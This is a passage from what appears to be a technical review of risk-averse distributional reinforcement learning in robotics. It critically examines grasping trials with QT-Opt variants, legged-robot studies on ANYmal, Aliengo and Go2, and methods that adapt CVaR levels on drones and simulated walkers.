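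Some popular measures fail these tests. Adding the variance to the mean can make a robot choose a controller that is never better and sometimes worse. For example, suppose four equally likely disturbances lead to costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under the first controller and 2, 2, 3 and 4 under the second. The second has a higher mean but a smaller variance, so it gets the lower, and therefore better, score of 3.44 against 3.75. A single quantile, which did not reflect the crashes in the ramp example, can break the rule that two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits.

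A measure has all six properties exactly when it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Such an average never gives a better outcome more weight than a worse one, so the risk-seeking Wang setting, CPW and Norm are outside the class that Majumdar and Pavone recommend. Bodnar and colleagues nevertheless cite Majumdar and Pavone's argument in support of distortion measures in general.

Majumdar and Pavone also doubt whether the two properties about combining costs make sense for low-level control, where a humanoid can't treat keeping its torso upright and aiming its gaze as separate tasks. A more basic problem for the grasping robots is that the argument assumes costs are in money, while the grasping reward has no term for damage. A failed grasp that snaps a gripper finger gets the same final reward as one that misses harmlessly.

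### The trial on physical arms

Bodnar and colleagues trained every policy for the physical test offline, using only recorded data from 559,642 real episodes collected over five months. Trained QT-Opt policies had produced 61 per cent of the episodes, and about a third of those included some random actions. A simple scripted policy had produced the other 39 per cent.

In each test round, a robot made six grasp attempts in a row from a bin holding two plastic bottles, a metal can, a paper bowl, a paper cup and a paper cup sleeve. Nobody put the grasped objects back during the round. Each of the seven robots completed five rounds, for a total of 210 attempts per policy. The counts below were calculated from the published success rates and rounded to whole grasps.

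| Policy | Attitude to risk | Successes in 210 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | neutral, no distribution | 147 | 70.0% |
| Q2R-Opt | neutral | 167 | 79.5% |
| Q2F-Opt | neutral | 172 | 82.0% |
| Q2F-Opt, CPW | plays down both extremes | 159 | 75.7% |
| Q2F-Opt, Norm | plays down both extremes | 169 | 80.5% |
| Q2F-Opt, Wang | risk-seeking | 164 | 78.1% |
| Q2F-Opt, power formula | risk-averse | 176 | 83.8% |
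| Q2F-Opt, CVaR at level 0.4 | risk-averse | 179 | 85.2% |
| Q2F-Opt, Wang | risk-averse | 184 | 87.6% |

The best risk-averse policy beat QT-Opt by 17.6 percentage points, but risk aversion accounts for only part of the gain. Switching from QT-Opt to the risk-neutral Q2F-Opt added 12 points, and the risk-averse Wang measure added another 5.6, or 12 grasps. The margin of error on each success rate is about 5 or 6 points. The smaller gain is more believable because all three risk-averse policies beat the neutral ones, and the risk-seeking policy did worse than both neutral distributional versions.

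The policies ranked in a similar order in separate simulated training runs, with smaller differences between them. These policies collected new data as they learned, and each figure is an average of five runs. QT-Opt reached 90.3 per cent, the neutral Q2F-Opt 92.8, the risk-averse settings between 93.3 and 95.0, and the risk-seeking policy 89.8, the lowest result.

The 12-point gain is larger but harder to attribute. Quantile QT-Opt also uses a different loss from QT-Opt, and Q2F-Opt changes how the network normalises its internal signals. One reviewer of the paper by Bodnar and colleagues complained on its conference page that it had no ablation study, a test that removes one change at a time. The paper's simulated experiments with offline training add to the doubt. On data from a full QT-Opt training run, the distributional critics improved only slightly on QT-Opt, and no method matched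 the 90 per cent success rate of the policy at the end of that run. On data from a nearly perfect policy, no method learned to grasp well. Bodnar and colleagues concluded that offline data must be diverse. The real recordings may have been diverse enough, but the offline simulations showed no gain comparable to the one on hardware.

The choice of objects may also affect the ranking a lot. A policy that always lifted the five easiest objects on the first try and never lifted the sixth would score 83 per cent. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. QT-Opt scored 70 per cent in the newer test, compared with the 87 per cent that Kalashnikov and colleagues reported for offline training. The newer test used a different robot, other objects and bins that emptied as the test went on.

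### What caution changed

Before closing the gripper, the risk-averse policies often readjusted it or pushed objects into a better position. Under CVaR at level 0.4, the robot would drop a poorly held object and grasp it again, mostly after lifting it out of a corner and moving it towards the middle of the bin. The risk-seeking policy often hit the bin and the objects hard, and it threw some objects out of the bin.

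It is not obvious why caution should raise the success rate. Without a time penalty or discounting, every return would be 0 or 1, and all these measures would favour the action with the highest chance of success, just as the mean does (CVaR would sometimes leave a tie). But in this task, taking longer to succeed reduces the return, because each extra step carries a penalty of 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9.

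Suppose that closing the gripper now succeeds with probability 0.8, and that adjusting it first takes one extra step and raises the probability to 0.85. Because of discounting, a success after the extra step is worth 0.89 instead of 1. The mean return is 0.80 for closing now and about 0.76 for adjusting first, so a risk-neutral policy closes now. CVaR at level 0.4 is 0.50 for closing now and about 0.56 for adjusting first, so a cautious policy adjusts and succeeds more often. If this explanation is right, caution partly offsets the incentive to finish quickly that the designers built into the reward, and a risk-neutral policy with less discounting might do just as well.

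Hardware tests by Kalashnikov and colleagues give this explanation mixed support. In an early version of QT-Opt that used only the camera image, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 cut the success rate from 53 to 28 per cent. But adding a penalty of 0.05 per step, which also rewards speed, raised it to 63 per cent.

Too much caution makes the robot stop without attempting a grasp. Ending the episode at once returns exactly 0, while a failed attempt returns slightly less because of the step penalties. If at least a quarter of attempts fail, the worst quarter of outcomes contains only failures, so at CVaR level 0.25 stopping at once has a higher CVaR than attempting a grasp. Most attempts fail early in training, so a policy can get stuck in this behaviour. In simulation, the policy trained at this level was prone to stopping immediately and its success rate fluctuated during training,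 though it ended at 93.3 per cent.

Bodnar and colleagues did not include that level in the physical test. The closest case on hardware was the paper cup sleeves, which are hard to grasp. The risk-averse policies often kept searching for an ideal position and never closed the gripper. The success rate covers all 210 attempts, so these attempts count as failures.

### Broken fingers

Bodnar and colleagues counted how many gripper fingers broke when they hit something hard. The three risk-averse policies together broke one finger in 630 attempts. The three neutral policies together broke eight in the same number of attempts, four of them under QT-Opt. The risk-seeking policy broke four in 210 attempts.

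Bodnar and colleagues regard this as a good sign that risk-averse policies are safer, but say they have too few samples for statistical significance. The fairest comparison leaves out QT-Opt, since it differs in more than how it handles risk. Without it, there was one breakage in 630 cautious attempts and four in 420 neutral ones. If every attempt had the same chance of breaking a finger, the cautious policies would have had at most one of the five breakages about 9 per cent of the time. The evidence is suggestive, and stronger than a description of gentler movements, but a repeat of the trial could easily narrow the difference.

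Since the reward ignores damage, any protection must be indirect. Perhaps hard contacts often led to failed grasps in the recorded data, so that avoiding failures also meant avoiding hard contacts. If so, the robot would not be protected from a forceful movement that reliably picks up the object but occasionally breaks a finger.

### Later work

The trial would be hard to repeat. Slides from a University of Toronto course describe the original QT-Opt as an "immense undertaking with 7 robots and weeks of experimentation" and "not easily replicable". In *Integration of Efficient Deep Q-Network Techniques Into QT-Opt Reinforcement Learning Structure*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Quantile QT-Opt to run on a single computer and combined it with other improvements to Q-learning. The combination learned faster on a simulated task in which an arm reaches for a target. They used only the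 risk-neutral version and did not test grasping, so their results do not show whether caution raises the success rate or protects the gripper fingers.

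## Four-legged robots trained to avoid falls

A legged robot that falls may break something or lie there until a person picks it up. Two groups used return distributions to make four-legged robots more cautious, and both published their work at the 2024 International Conference on Robotics and Automation. Schneider and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave the ANYmal robot a risk setting that an operator can change while it walks. Shi, Bai and colleagues trained an Aliengo robot to stay upright under unexpected pushes and loads (*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, 2023).

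Both groups adapted proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that engineers commonly use to train walking robots in simulation.

### Putting caution into PPO

PPO alternates between collecting data and improving the policy. Thousands of simulated robots follow the current policy for a fixed number of steps. For each action, the algorithm estimates an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic had predicted. The update then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

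The estimate starts from the critic's error over a single step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V(s) is the expected return from state s. If the critic predicts 5, and the robot then receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state worth 6, the error at γ = 0.9 is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. The advantage adds the errors from later steps with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + λγδₜ₊₁ + (λγ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The estimate relies on the critic's value for the next state when λ = 0, and mostly on the rewards the robot collected when λ is close to 1.

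A large update based on noisy estimates can ruin a policy, so PPO limits each one. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability when the robots collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, ρ′A), where ρ′ is ρ restricted to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε

With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain until the robots collect new data.

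Schneider and colleagues changed only the critic's part in this. Their critic predicts N quantiles of the return from each state, θ₁(s) to θ_N(s), and a distorted mean replaces V(s) in the advantage:

V_risk(s) = Σₖ [g(k/N) − g((k − 1)/N)] θₖ(s)

The method, called distributional PPO (DPPO), mainly used the Wang measure. As in the grasping trial, g gives the share of the weight that goes to the worst outcomes. The worst tenth of outcomes gets 59 per cent of the weight at the most cautious setting in training and 0.3 per cent at the most risk-seeking setting.

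Suppose a robot faces a step. An attempt to climb it succeeds with probability 0.7. A successful climb returns 10, a failed climb returns −5, and standing still returns 4. The mean return for attempting the climb is 5.5, so a risk-neutral robot attempts it. The cautious setting raises the weight on failure from 0.3 to 0.84, which lowers the value of an attempt to −2.5, so the robot stays where it is. The risk-seeking setting instead raises the value to 9.7.

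The policy takes the risk setting as an input alongside the commanded velocity. During training, each simulated robot receives a random setting, so a single network learns the whole range of behaviour. The critic learns the undistorted return distribution using the multi-step distributional Bellman equation.

The extra weight on bad outcomes affects the policy only through the values of later states, because V(sₜ) in the one-step error is the same whatever the robot does. If a single lunge decided whether the robot got up the step, PPO would average the sampled outcomes of that lunge with equal weight, and a cautious robot at the foot of the step would lunge as readily as a neutral one. But the critic would give the foot of the step a low value, so the robot would learn not to walk up to it. A real climb takes many control steps, so caution can also affect the robot's actions during the climb.

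### ANYmal in simulation

Schneider and colleagues first checked that the new critic did not harm ordinary learning. They trained ten policies each with DPPO, PPO and DSAC, an earlier distributional method, using the plain mean for DPPO. The average return was 27.62 for DPPO, 27.86 for PPO and 21.1 for DSAC. DPPO reused settings that other engineers had tuned for PPO, so a small improvement may have been possible. But these results show no gain like the 12 points that came with the distributional critic in the grasping trial.

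Schneider and colleagues then varied the risk setting. More cautious robots had fewer episodes end early but followed the commanded velocity less accurately. The return, computed with the original reward, generally rose with caution. They suggest that risk-seeking robots kept trying high-reward actions that often failed. They trained only one policy per variant, so small differences between variants could be due to chance.

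The CVaR version did clearly worse than the other DPPO variants. This is probably because CVaR, unlike the Wang measure, ignores the best outcomes, so training does not reward the policy for improving them. Schneider and colleagues give the same explanation. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained their own version of DPPO ten times with CVaR at level 0.25 and also found that it tended to learn less from successes. Muni and colleagues list this "blindness to success" among the known weaknesses of methods that adjust a policy directly to raise its CVaR.

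Schneider and colleagues tried to get the same behaviour from ordinary PPO by changing the reward in two ways, one of which used the risk setting to scale the reward for following the commanded velocity. Both produced lower returns than DPPO. At the most cautious setting of the velocity-scaling method, the velocity reward was zero and the robot learned to stop walking.

An operator also drove a simulated robot around an obstacle course. With the risk-seeking setting, the robot always tried to cross a 55 cm barrier and usually succeeded, but it fell on most descents of a steep staircase. With the cautious setting, it descended the stairs safely every time but did not attempt the barrier or an 85 cm drop. In the paper, the staircase comparison comes closest to showing fewer falls on the same task, but Schneider and colleagues give no counts for it.

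### Forty-five trials on two steps

In the hardware test, Schneider and colleagues commanded ANYmal to walk up a step of 27 or 41 cm at 1.2 metres per second. They recorded a refusal if the robot made no real attempt and a failure if it tried but did not get onto the step. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Step | Risk setting | Refusals | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
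| 27 cm | averse | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 cm | neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 27 cm | seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 41 cm | averse | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 cm | neutral | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 41 cm | seeking | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The paper is inconsistent on two details. Its text gives 7 trials per setting on the lower step and 8 on the higher one, but the percentages only fit 8 on the lower and 7 on the higher. Its method section uses positive numbers for caution, but the hardware table lists the cautious setting as −1.5. The verbal labels are probably right, because the robots labeled "averse" accounted for most of the refusals.

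On the higher step, caution prevented six failures without reducing the number of completed climbs, since no setting got the robot up in 15 attempts. On the lower step, the risk-seeking setting had the most successes and the fewest failures. The cautious robot failed four of the six times it attempted this step, while the risk-seeking robot failed three times out of eight. The numbers are too small to rank the settings with any confidence, but they provide no evidence that a cautious attempt is safer than a risk-seeking one.

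In this table, a failure is any attempt that does not get the robot up the step, whether or not the robot falls. Schneider and colleagues do not report how many attempts ended in a fall. They also did not test a PPO policy on hardware, so we can't compare DPPO with the standard method on the physical robot. The trials do show that an operator can control how readily the robot attempts a step.

That control could be useful even with an inaccurate simulator. In simulation, the risk-seeking robot usually got over a 55 cm barrier, yet the physical one never climbed a 41 cm step. The two obstacles differ, but the critic probably greatly overestimated how often the robot would succeed. The cautious setting compensated by giving more weight to the failures the critic did predict. The neutral robot attempted the higher step every time, perhaps because of the same overestimate, or because the robot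 loses little reward when it fails but stays standing.

Refusal is only useful if the robot refuses the right things. In its cautious setting, ANYmal refused the impossible step more often (six of seven trials) than the possible one (two of eight). In *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, Brunner, Miki and colleagues (2024) obtained refusals differently, by giving the policy an estimate of how uncertain the robot is about the ground around it. The estimate comes partly from the disagreement within an ensemble. When they taped over the front depth camera of an ANYmal, the robot refused to walk forward until its side cameras had seen the area, and then went on. The refusal therefore depended on the missing information, though the paper does not report the number of hardware runs.

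### Aliengo and the rare penalties

Shi and colleagues wanted the Aliengo, a robot weighing about 21 kg, to recover from things it could not detect in advance. They gave its policy no cameras, only measurements of the robot's own motion, its joints and the direction of gravity, so it cannot see an obstacle ahead and avoid it.

Shi and colleagues built risk into the reward in their method, RALL (risk-averse legged locomotion). At each step where the robot exceeds a limit on pitch, roll, joint speed, joint acceleration or joint torque, it has a 0.0001 probability of receiving a penalty of between 20 and 150. RALL predicts the return distribution with a learned quantile function of the kind Dabney and colleagues introduced. It then computes the advantage using CVaR at level 0.5, which is the average of the worse half of outcomes.

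The researchers compared RALL in simulation with ordinary PPO, with PPO trained over a wider range of randomised conditions, and with RMA, in which a second network learns to infer hidden features of the environment. The robots carried a 2 kg ball rolling in a box, a 4.5 kg robot arm held still, or the same arm moving. The table gives the average share of an episode that the robot completed before falling.

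| Load | Conditions | PPO | PPO, wider range | RMA | RALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | flat | 54% | 23% | 34% | 96% |
| Rolling ball | rough, with pushes | 19% | 15% | 19% | 30% |
| Fixed arm | flat | 19% | 23% | 32% | 99% |
| Fixed arm | rough, with pushes | 13% | 15% | 15% | 32% |
| Moving arm | flat | 30% | 25% | 24% | 52% |
| Moving arm | rough, with pushes | 21% | 18% | 22% | 29% |

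RALL did best in every condition, by a wide margin on flat ground and a much smaller one on rough ground. In simulation, it landed safely from a 40 cm platform in 93 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for PPO and 44 per cent for RMA, but its success rate dropped to 31 per cent at 45 cm. The robots faced the same loads and terrain, so the results are evidence of fewer falls and not just fewer attempts. However, a robot standing still would score well on time before falling, and Shi and colleagues do not report how closely each policy followed its commands in these tests.

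### How much can doubling the bad outcomes do?

Shi and colleagues argue that penalties this rare barely change the mean return but have a large effect on the worst case. At level 0.5, however, CVaR can at most double the weight of any outcome, because of the 1/α cap in the identity described earlier. It can therefore at most double the average amount the penalties subtract from the return.

The penalties are tiny compared with the reward for following the commanded velocity. They add up to 470 across the five limits, so a robot that exceeded every limit at every step would lose 470 × 0.0001 = 0.047 per step on average, counting each limit once. Velocity tracking earns up to 5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return covers roughly 100 steps, so the penalties could reduce the mean by at most 4.7 and the CVaR by at most 9.4, while velocity tracking is worth up to 500. Doubling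 the penalties in ordinary PPO would have at least as much effect as using the CVaR. The penalties would matter far more at level 0.01, where they could reduce the CVaR by up to 100 times as much as the mean.

Ordinary falls could more plausibly affect which gait the robot learns. A fall ends the episode and can lose the robot hundreds in future reward. If a fall loses 500 and happens with probability 0.02, the average loss is 10, and doubling the weight given to falls adds another 10. This is still only 2 per cent of the possible tracking reward, but it may be enough to favour a steadier gait over a slightly faster one.

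Even the doubling applies only partly to falls that quickly follow an action. Shi and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so the advantage estimate uses an average of about 20 steps of sampled rewards, or 0.4 seconds at 50 steps per second, before it relies on the critic's value. PPO weights good and bad samples equally over that time, so caution mainly affects actions that leave the robot at risk of falling later.

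RALL's critic, like ANYmal's, learns from undistorted quantiles, so the doubling does not compound from step to step as it does with dynamic risk. But RALL applies the doubling again in each state, which can make the robot more cautious over a whole episode than applying CVaR at level 0.5 once.

The test loads are another problem for this explanation. During training, the simulator varied the mass of the robot's body by between −0.5 and +1 kg. A 4.5 kg arm is well outside that range, so the simulated outcomes that CVaR reweights include no load that heavy. CVaR could therefore help with the arm only if the gait it favoured under pushes and small changes in mass also suited heavy loads. That is quite possible, since a robot that balances well under one disturbance may also do so under another.

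The distributional critic might also have improved learning by itself, or the penalties might have helped without CVaR. Shi and colleagues do not report whether they gave the compared policies the same penalties. Testing a RALL policy at level 1, with everything else unchanged, would isolate the effect of caution. They trained such a policy for another experiment but left it out of the load and platform tests. The simulated gain is therefore large, but how much of it comes from the doubling of bad outcomes is unknown.

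### The disturbances on the physical Aliengo

The project page (Shi, 2024), which has the same title as the paper, lists what the physical robot withstood. People hit it with a 5 kg ball, kicked it from various directions and pulled one of its legs. It stepped down from a 30 cm platform and carried a 4 kg arm. It also carried a box in which a 3 kg iron ball rolled around and hit the sides. Outdoors, it walked over a soil slope and through thick vegetation.

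These tests are demanding, and several go beyond the training conditions. They show that a policy trained with RALL can transfer from simulation to the robot and survive these disturbances at least once. But neither the paper nor the page reports the number of attempts or falls, and no other policy faced the same kicks, so it is unclear whether an ordinary PPO policy would also have recovered. The only evidence comparing the policies comes from simulation.

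### Switching on the spread of returns

A policy trained for bad conditions may do worse in good ones, so Shi and colleagues added a switch between a cautious policy, trained at level 0.5, and a neutral one. The switch depends on the interquartile range of the predicted return, which is the difference between its 75 per cent and 25 per cent quantiles. The robot uses the cautious policy when this range is wide and the neutral one otherwise.

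They tested the switch on a simulated track that combined easy ground with platforms and obstacles, while random forces pushed the robots. The range widened as robots stepped down from a platform or crossed an obstacle. Over ten episodes with 50 robots, switching gave higher returns than any single policy at the 25, 50 and 75 per cent quantiles. Shi and colleagues did not count falls in this experiment or try the switch on the physical robot.

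They chose the interquartile range over the variance because outliers affect it less. This can be a drawback for a switch meant to prevent accidents. In the ramp example, where the robot tips over with probability 0.05, both quartiles are +10, so the range is zero and the robot would keep using the neutral policy. The range only changes once bad outcomes make up about a quarter of the total. It could still work well when a robot has already stumbled and has a high chance of falling, but it would give little warning of a rare fall.

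### Comparisons on other physical robots

Zeng and Dixit compared their method with a PPO baseline, which both earlier hardware tests lacked. They trained policies for a Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot, on flat simulated ground. Their method maximises the mean return while keeping the CVaR above a threshold that rises during training. It estimates the CVaR from sampled returns and needs no distributional critic.

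On a physical ramp, PPO succeeded in 30 per cent of trials, the policy at level 0.25 in 70 per cent and the policy at level 0.05 in 55 per cent. On artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath, where the robot had to stay on its feet and follow commands for 80 seconds, the rates were 55, 60 and 85 per cent respectively. Zeng and Dixit state that they ran 15 trials per policy on each surface, but these percentages would fit 20 trials rather than 15.

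The most cautious policy succeeded in 55 per cent of trials and was unable to climb the ramp in 30 per cent, which leaves 15 per cent for falls and other failures. PPO failed in 70 per cent, and Zeng and Dixit attribute its low success rate to losing balance on unexpected contact. Caution appears to have reduced falls while adding some failures in which the robot stayed upright but made no progress. One would not have predicted this result from simulation, where PPO had the highest return on a 20-degree incline.

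The largest counts come from ANYbotics, the company that makes ANYmal. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) kept the policy's objective risk-neutral and trained a separate quantile critic to predict a safety cost. This cost rises when the torso tilts too far, the legs fold up against the body, or a thigh or shank hits something. The simulator then gives the robot more practice in the conditions with the highest predicted costs.

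Each method was trained three times, and each trained policy crossed a 25 cm step 100 times. With the new method, the robot's shank hit the step in an average of 10.7 crossings per 100, compared with 25.7 under the standard training schedule and 29.0 under one that favours the conditions where the robot is improving fastest. On a staircase, the standard policy had shank collisions in 33 of 50 trips up and down, and the new policy had none. The new policy completed all 50 trips and the standard one 49, at practically the same speed, so it did not avoid collisions by refusing the stairs or walking more slowly.

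These are collisions, not falls, and the improvement did not extend to every kind of contact. On the single step, the robot scuffed its feet about twice as often as under the schedule based on improvement (29.0 against 14.3 per 100 crossings), though the safety cost does not include scuffs. It is also unclear whether using the bad tail of the cost distribution helped. In simulation, choosing conditions by the highest predicted costs gave a 93.1 per cent success rate, against 90.4 per cent when the same critic used the mean cost. Over six training runs, the difference averaged 2.7 percentage points with a standard deviation of 3.0, and Ovinnikov and colleagues caution against attributing it to the tail alone.

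## Robots that change their caution while moving

ANYmal's operator could change its caution by hand, and Shi and colleagues switched between a cautious policy and a neutral one. Other groups have tried to adjust caution automatically, because a level that suits open space may be wrong for moving between obstacles.

*Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) shows the problem on a simulated Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter that has to reach a goal without knowing where the obstacles are. Its four laser sensors point in different directions, so it cannot detect an obstacle between the beams. The table covers 100 random layouts with 12 obstacles and a limit of 20 seconds per flight. The timeouts are calculated from the other two rates.

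| CVaR level | Success | Collision | Timeout | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
| 1 (neutral) | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| adaptive | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

The risk-neutral drone often crashed and the most cautious one often ran out of time, so their success rates were almost the same.

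Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the best CVaR level changes unpredictably with the conditions, which would make it hard to choose a fixed level by testing several. They had an agent cross a grid with lava while wind pushed it off course, and tried CVaR levels in steps of 0.1. The best level was 0.5 in a strong south wind, 0.1 in a light north wind and 0.9 in a light east wind. In the east wind, failure rates ranged from 34 to 49 per cent across the levels. Chance alone could explain this range, because they ran only 100 episodes per level, and with that few, the highest and lowest measured rates among ten policies that all fail 44 per cent of the time would typically differ by about 15 points. The drone's collisions and timeouts are better evidence of the problem with fixed levels.

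### Leaving the choice to an operator

In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) let a person choose the robot's risk level. Soft actor-critic trains a policy and a critic together and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. In their version, both networks take the risk level as an extra input and train on many levels. The operator can then change the level without retraining, as with ANYmal, but no rule updates it automatically.

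They report better performance and safety than their baselines in simulated navigation. They also drove a physical robot through an office 18 times, twice per setting, and compared the method with ordinary soft actor-critic and its distributional version, DSAC. This hardware comparison is very small. By the formula given earlier, two runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 78 per cent.

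### Following the spread of returns

Liu and colleagues' drone sets its own level from the lower half of the predicted return distribution. Let V be the average squared distance between the quantiles in that half and the median. At each step, the drone compares V with its previous value and lowers the CVaR level if V has risen. Liu and colleagues describe this as forecasting, but the successive changes add up to the difference between the current V and the first one. With their settings, the rule reduces to

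level = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(V − c))

where c depends only on the starting values. If c = 4.5, the level is 0.99 at V = 0, 0.55 at V = 4.5 and 0.11 at V = 9. The drone therefore reacts to the current spread and does not anticipate a later one.

Rare failures can raise V even when they don't affect the interquartile range. In the ramp example, crashes make up a tenth of the lower half and lie 50 below the median, so V is 0.1 × 50² = 250, the level drops to 0.1 and the robot avoids the ramp. This works only if the critic's quantiles include the crash. Liu and colleagues trained with 16 quantiles at a time. If V also uses 16 evenly spaced levels, the lowest is at 6.25 per cent, just above the 5 per cent of runs that crash, so V is zero and the robot drives onto the ramp.

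Liu and colleagues' rule also differs from the update that CVaR over a whole episode requires. For the delivery robot, the correct level rose from 0.2 to 2/3 after the first slip, because some of the bad luck had already happened. But the slip raises V from 0.18 to 0.6, so the rule would make the robot more cautious. This may be sensible near an obstacle, although it no longer optimises a single risk measure for the whole flight.

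In simulation with 12 obstacles, the adaptive drone collided about as rarely as the most cautious one and succeeded in 11 more flights out of 100. Compared with the best fixed level of caution, it had only three more successes but ten fewer collisions. Liu and colleagues also flew a physical Crazyflie, using a motion-capture system to supply its position. They report that the adaptive policy also balanced speed and safety better than the risk-neutral and risk-averse baselines in these flights.

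### Following novelty

Schubert and colleagues use a separate signal for how unfamiliar the current state is. They keep one network fixed at random weights and train a second to reproduce its outputs. The second network becomes accurate on states it sees often, so a large error u indicates an unusual state. After dividing u by its running average, they set

CVaR level = exp(−u)

An average error of 1 gives a level of 0.37, while an error of 0.2 gives 0.82. The reasoning is that an agent avoids failures during training and so sees states near failures less often, which means unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous.

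They tested the method only in simulation, with five training runs per variant. On a four-legged walker whose mass and foot friction varied by up to 20 per cent, the method scored at least 14 per cent higher than the neutral agent and three fixed levels of caution. On a hopping robot, it roughly matched the best fixed level.

The largest safety gain came on a two-legged walker crossing rough terrain. By the end of training, the adaptive agent fell about a quarter as often as the neutral agent and a seventh as often as the agents with fixed caution. Yet the agents at fixed levels of 0.5 and 0.75 earned higher average returns than the adaptive agent. The task mainly rewards distance and deducts 100 for a fall, so the adaptive agent must have covered less ground. Some of its safety therefore probably came from slower progress.

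In these experiments, the level affects only how training updates the policy network. The trained walker can behave differently in different states, but it does not become more cautious when it enters an unfamiliar place.

### A Go2 on its hind legs

In *Bipedalism for Quadrupedal Robots*, Zhang, Corcodel and Zhao (2025) trained a Unitree Go2 to stand up and walk on its hind legs, which frees the front legs for pushing and carrying. They used distributional PPO with the Wang measure, the same combination as on ANYmal, but changed the risk setting automatically during training.

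Their signal is the coefficient of variation, CV = σ/μ, the standard deviation of the predicted return divided by its mean. They divide by the mean because returns grow as the robot learns, so the standard deviation alone would grow even if the robot became no less certain. The ratio would be erratic if the mean were near zero and would change sign if the mean were negative. Their reward is designed to be non-negative, which largely avoids the sign change.

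In the Wang formula given earlier, a positive b means caution and a negative b means risk-seeking. At step t of a training run of T steps, the rule is

b = (b₀ − b_T) exp(−(t/T)/CV) + b_T

The designers chose b₀ = 0 and b_T = −0.2. Suppose training is half finished and the average return distribution has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. Then CV = 0.5, the exponent is −0.5/0.5 = −1, and

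b = 0.2 × 0.368 − 0.2 = −0.126

If the standard deviation were 2, CV would be 0.1 and b would be −0.199. The worst tenth of outcomes gets 8.0 per cent of the weight in the first case and 6.9 per cent in the second, compared with 10 per cent under the plain mean. Higher uncertainty therefore makes the policy less optimistic, but no positive CV makes it cautious, because the setting starts at neutral and moves towards risk-seeking.

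The rule averages CV over the whole training batch, so every state in the batch gets the same b, although Zhang, Corcodel and Zhao describe the method as conservative in uncertain states and optimistic in familiar ones. For a bell-shaped return distribution, the Wang measure equals μ − bσ. With b = −0.126 and a mean of 20, a state with standard deviation 10 is valued at 21.3 and one with standard deviation 5 at 20.6. The policy therefore favours the more uncertain state, contrary to their description. This preference could still help training, since a robot has to try some precarious movements to learn to stand on two legs.

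In simulation, 96.4 per cent of episodes ended without a crash, averaged over a range of walking speeds. The figures were 96.2 per cent for both neutral distributional PPO and ordinary PPO, and 92.2 per cent for a fixed cautious setting of b = 0.2. The differences were much larger when a downward force of 10 newtons pulled on each front leg and the robot had to walk at 1 metre per second:

| Training | Success under load | Reported spread |
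|---|---|---|
| adaptive | 60.1% | ± 41.8 |
| cautious | 32.7% | ± 26.8 |
| neutral | 1.6% | ± 0.9 |
| ordinary PPO | 2.9% | ± 0.3 |

The spread presumably describes differences between the three training runs. If so, at least one adaptive policy did far worse than the average. Strangely, both the cautious setting and the mostly risk-seeking one did much better than neutral training. Extra weight on bad outcomes might explain the cautious setting's gain, but it can hardly explain the gain from the mostly risk-seeking setting, which gives them less weight. Perhaps both settings happened to produce postures that cope better with a load on the front legs.

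The robot never learned to walk with the setting fixed at −0.2, so reaching that setting gradually matters. But the gradual change may be enough without the coefficient of variation (CV). With CV held constant, the formula still moves smoothly from neutral to risk-seeking, and Zhang, Corcodel and Zhao did not test such a schedule.

The physical Go2 used one policy to stand up, walk, turn, push a cart, feel for an obstacle with its front legs and carry a payload. The demonstration included no baseline policy for comparison, and the paper does not give the number of trials or falls. The rule operates only during training, so the physical robot does not adjust its risk setting as it walks.

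### Assuming the worst weights

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, avoid choosing a level for each situation. For every action, their method looks for the weights on the predicted quantiles that give the lowest average, within a limited distance of equal weights:

value = the minimum over w of Σ wₖzₖ, where Σ wₖ log(K wₖ) ≤ ρ

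Here z₁ to z_K are the quantiles, and the weights w are nonnegative and sum to one. In the solution, wₖ is proportional to exp(−λzₖ), so lower returns get more weight. The method adjusts λ until the weights reach the limit ρ, and the robot then takes the action with the highest value. The weights change with each predicted distribution, although ρ stays fixed.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues chose ρ = 0.005 for a simulated boat. In the ramp example, the same ρ raises the crash probability from 5 to about 7.3 per cent and lowers policy A's value from 7.5 to about 6.3. That is still above B's 6, so the robot would take the ramp. For small ρ, the method subtracts roughly √(2ρ) standard deviations from the mean, which is 0.1 for the boat. For a simulated indoor drone, they used ρ = 0.0001, which subtracts only 0.014 standard deviations and is almost risk-neutral.

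They also changed training so that the agent chooses actions using randomly varied quantile weights, with the variation fading as training proceeds. They prove that the resulting error in the critic fades too, so in theory the critic ends up close to ordinary risk-neutral values. The random weights therefore serve as exploration.

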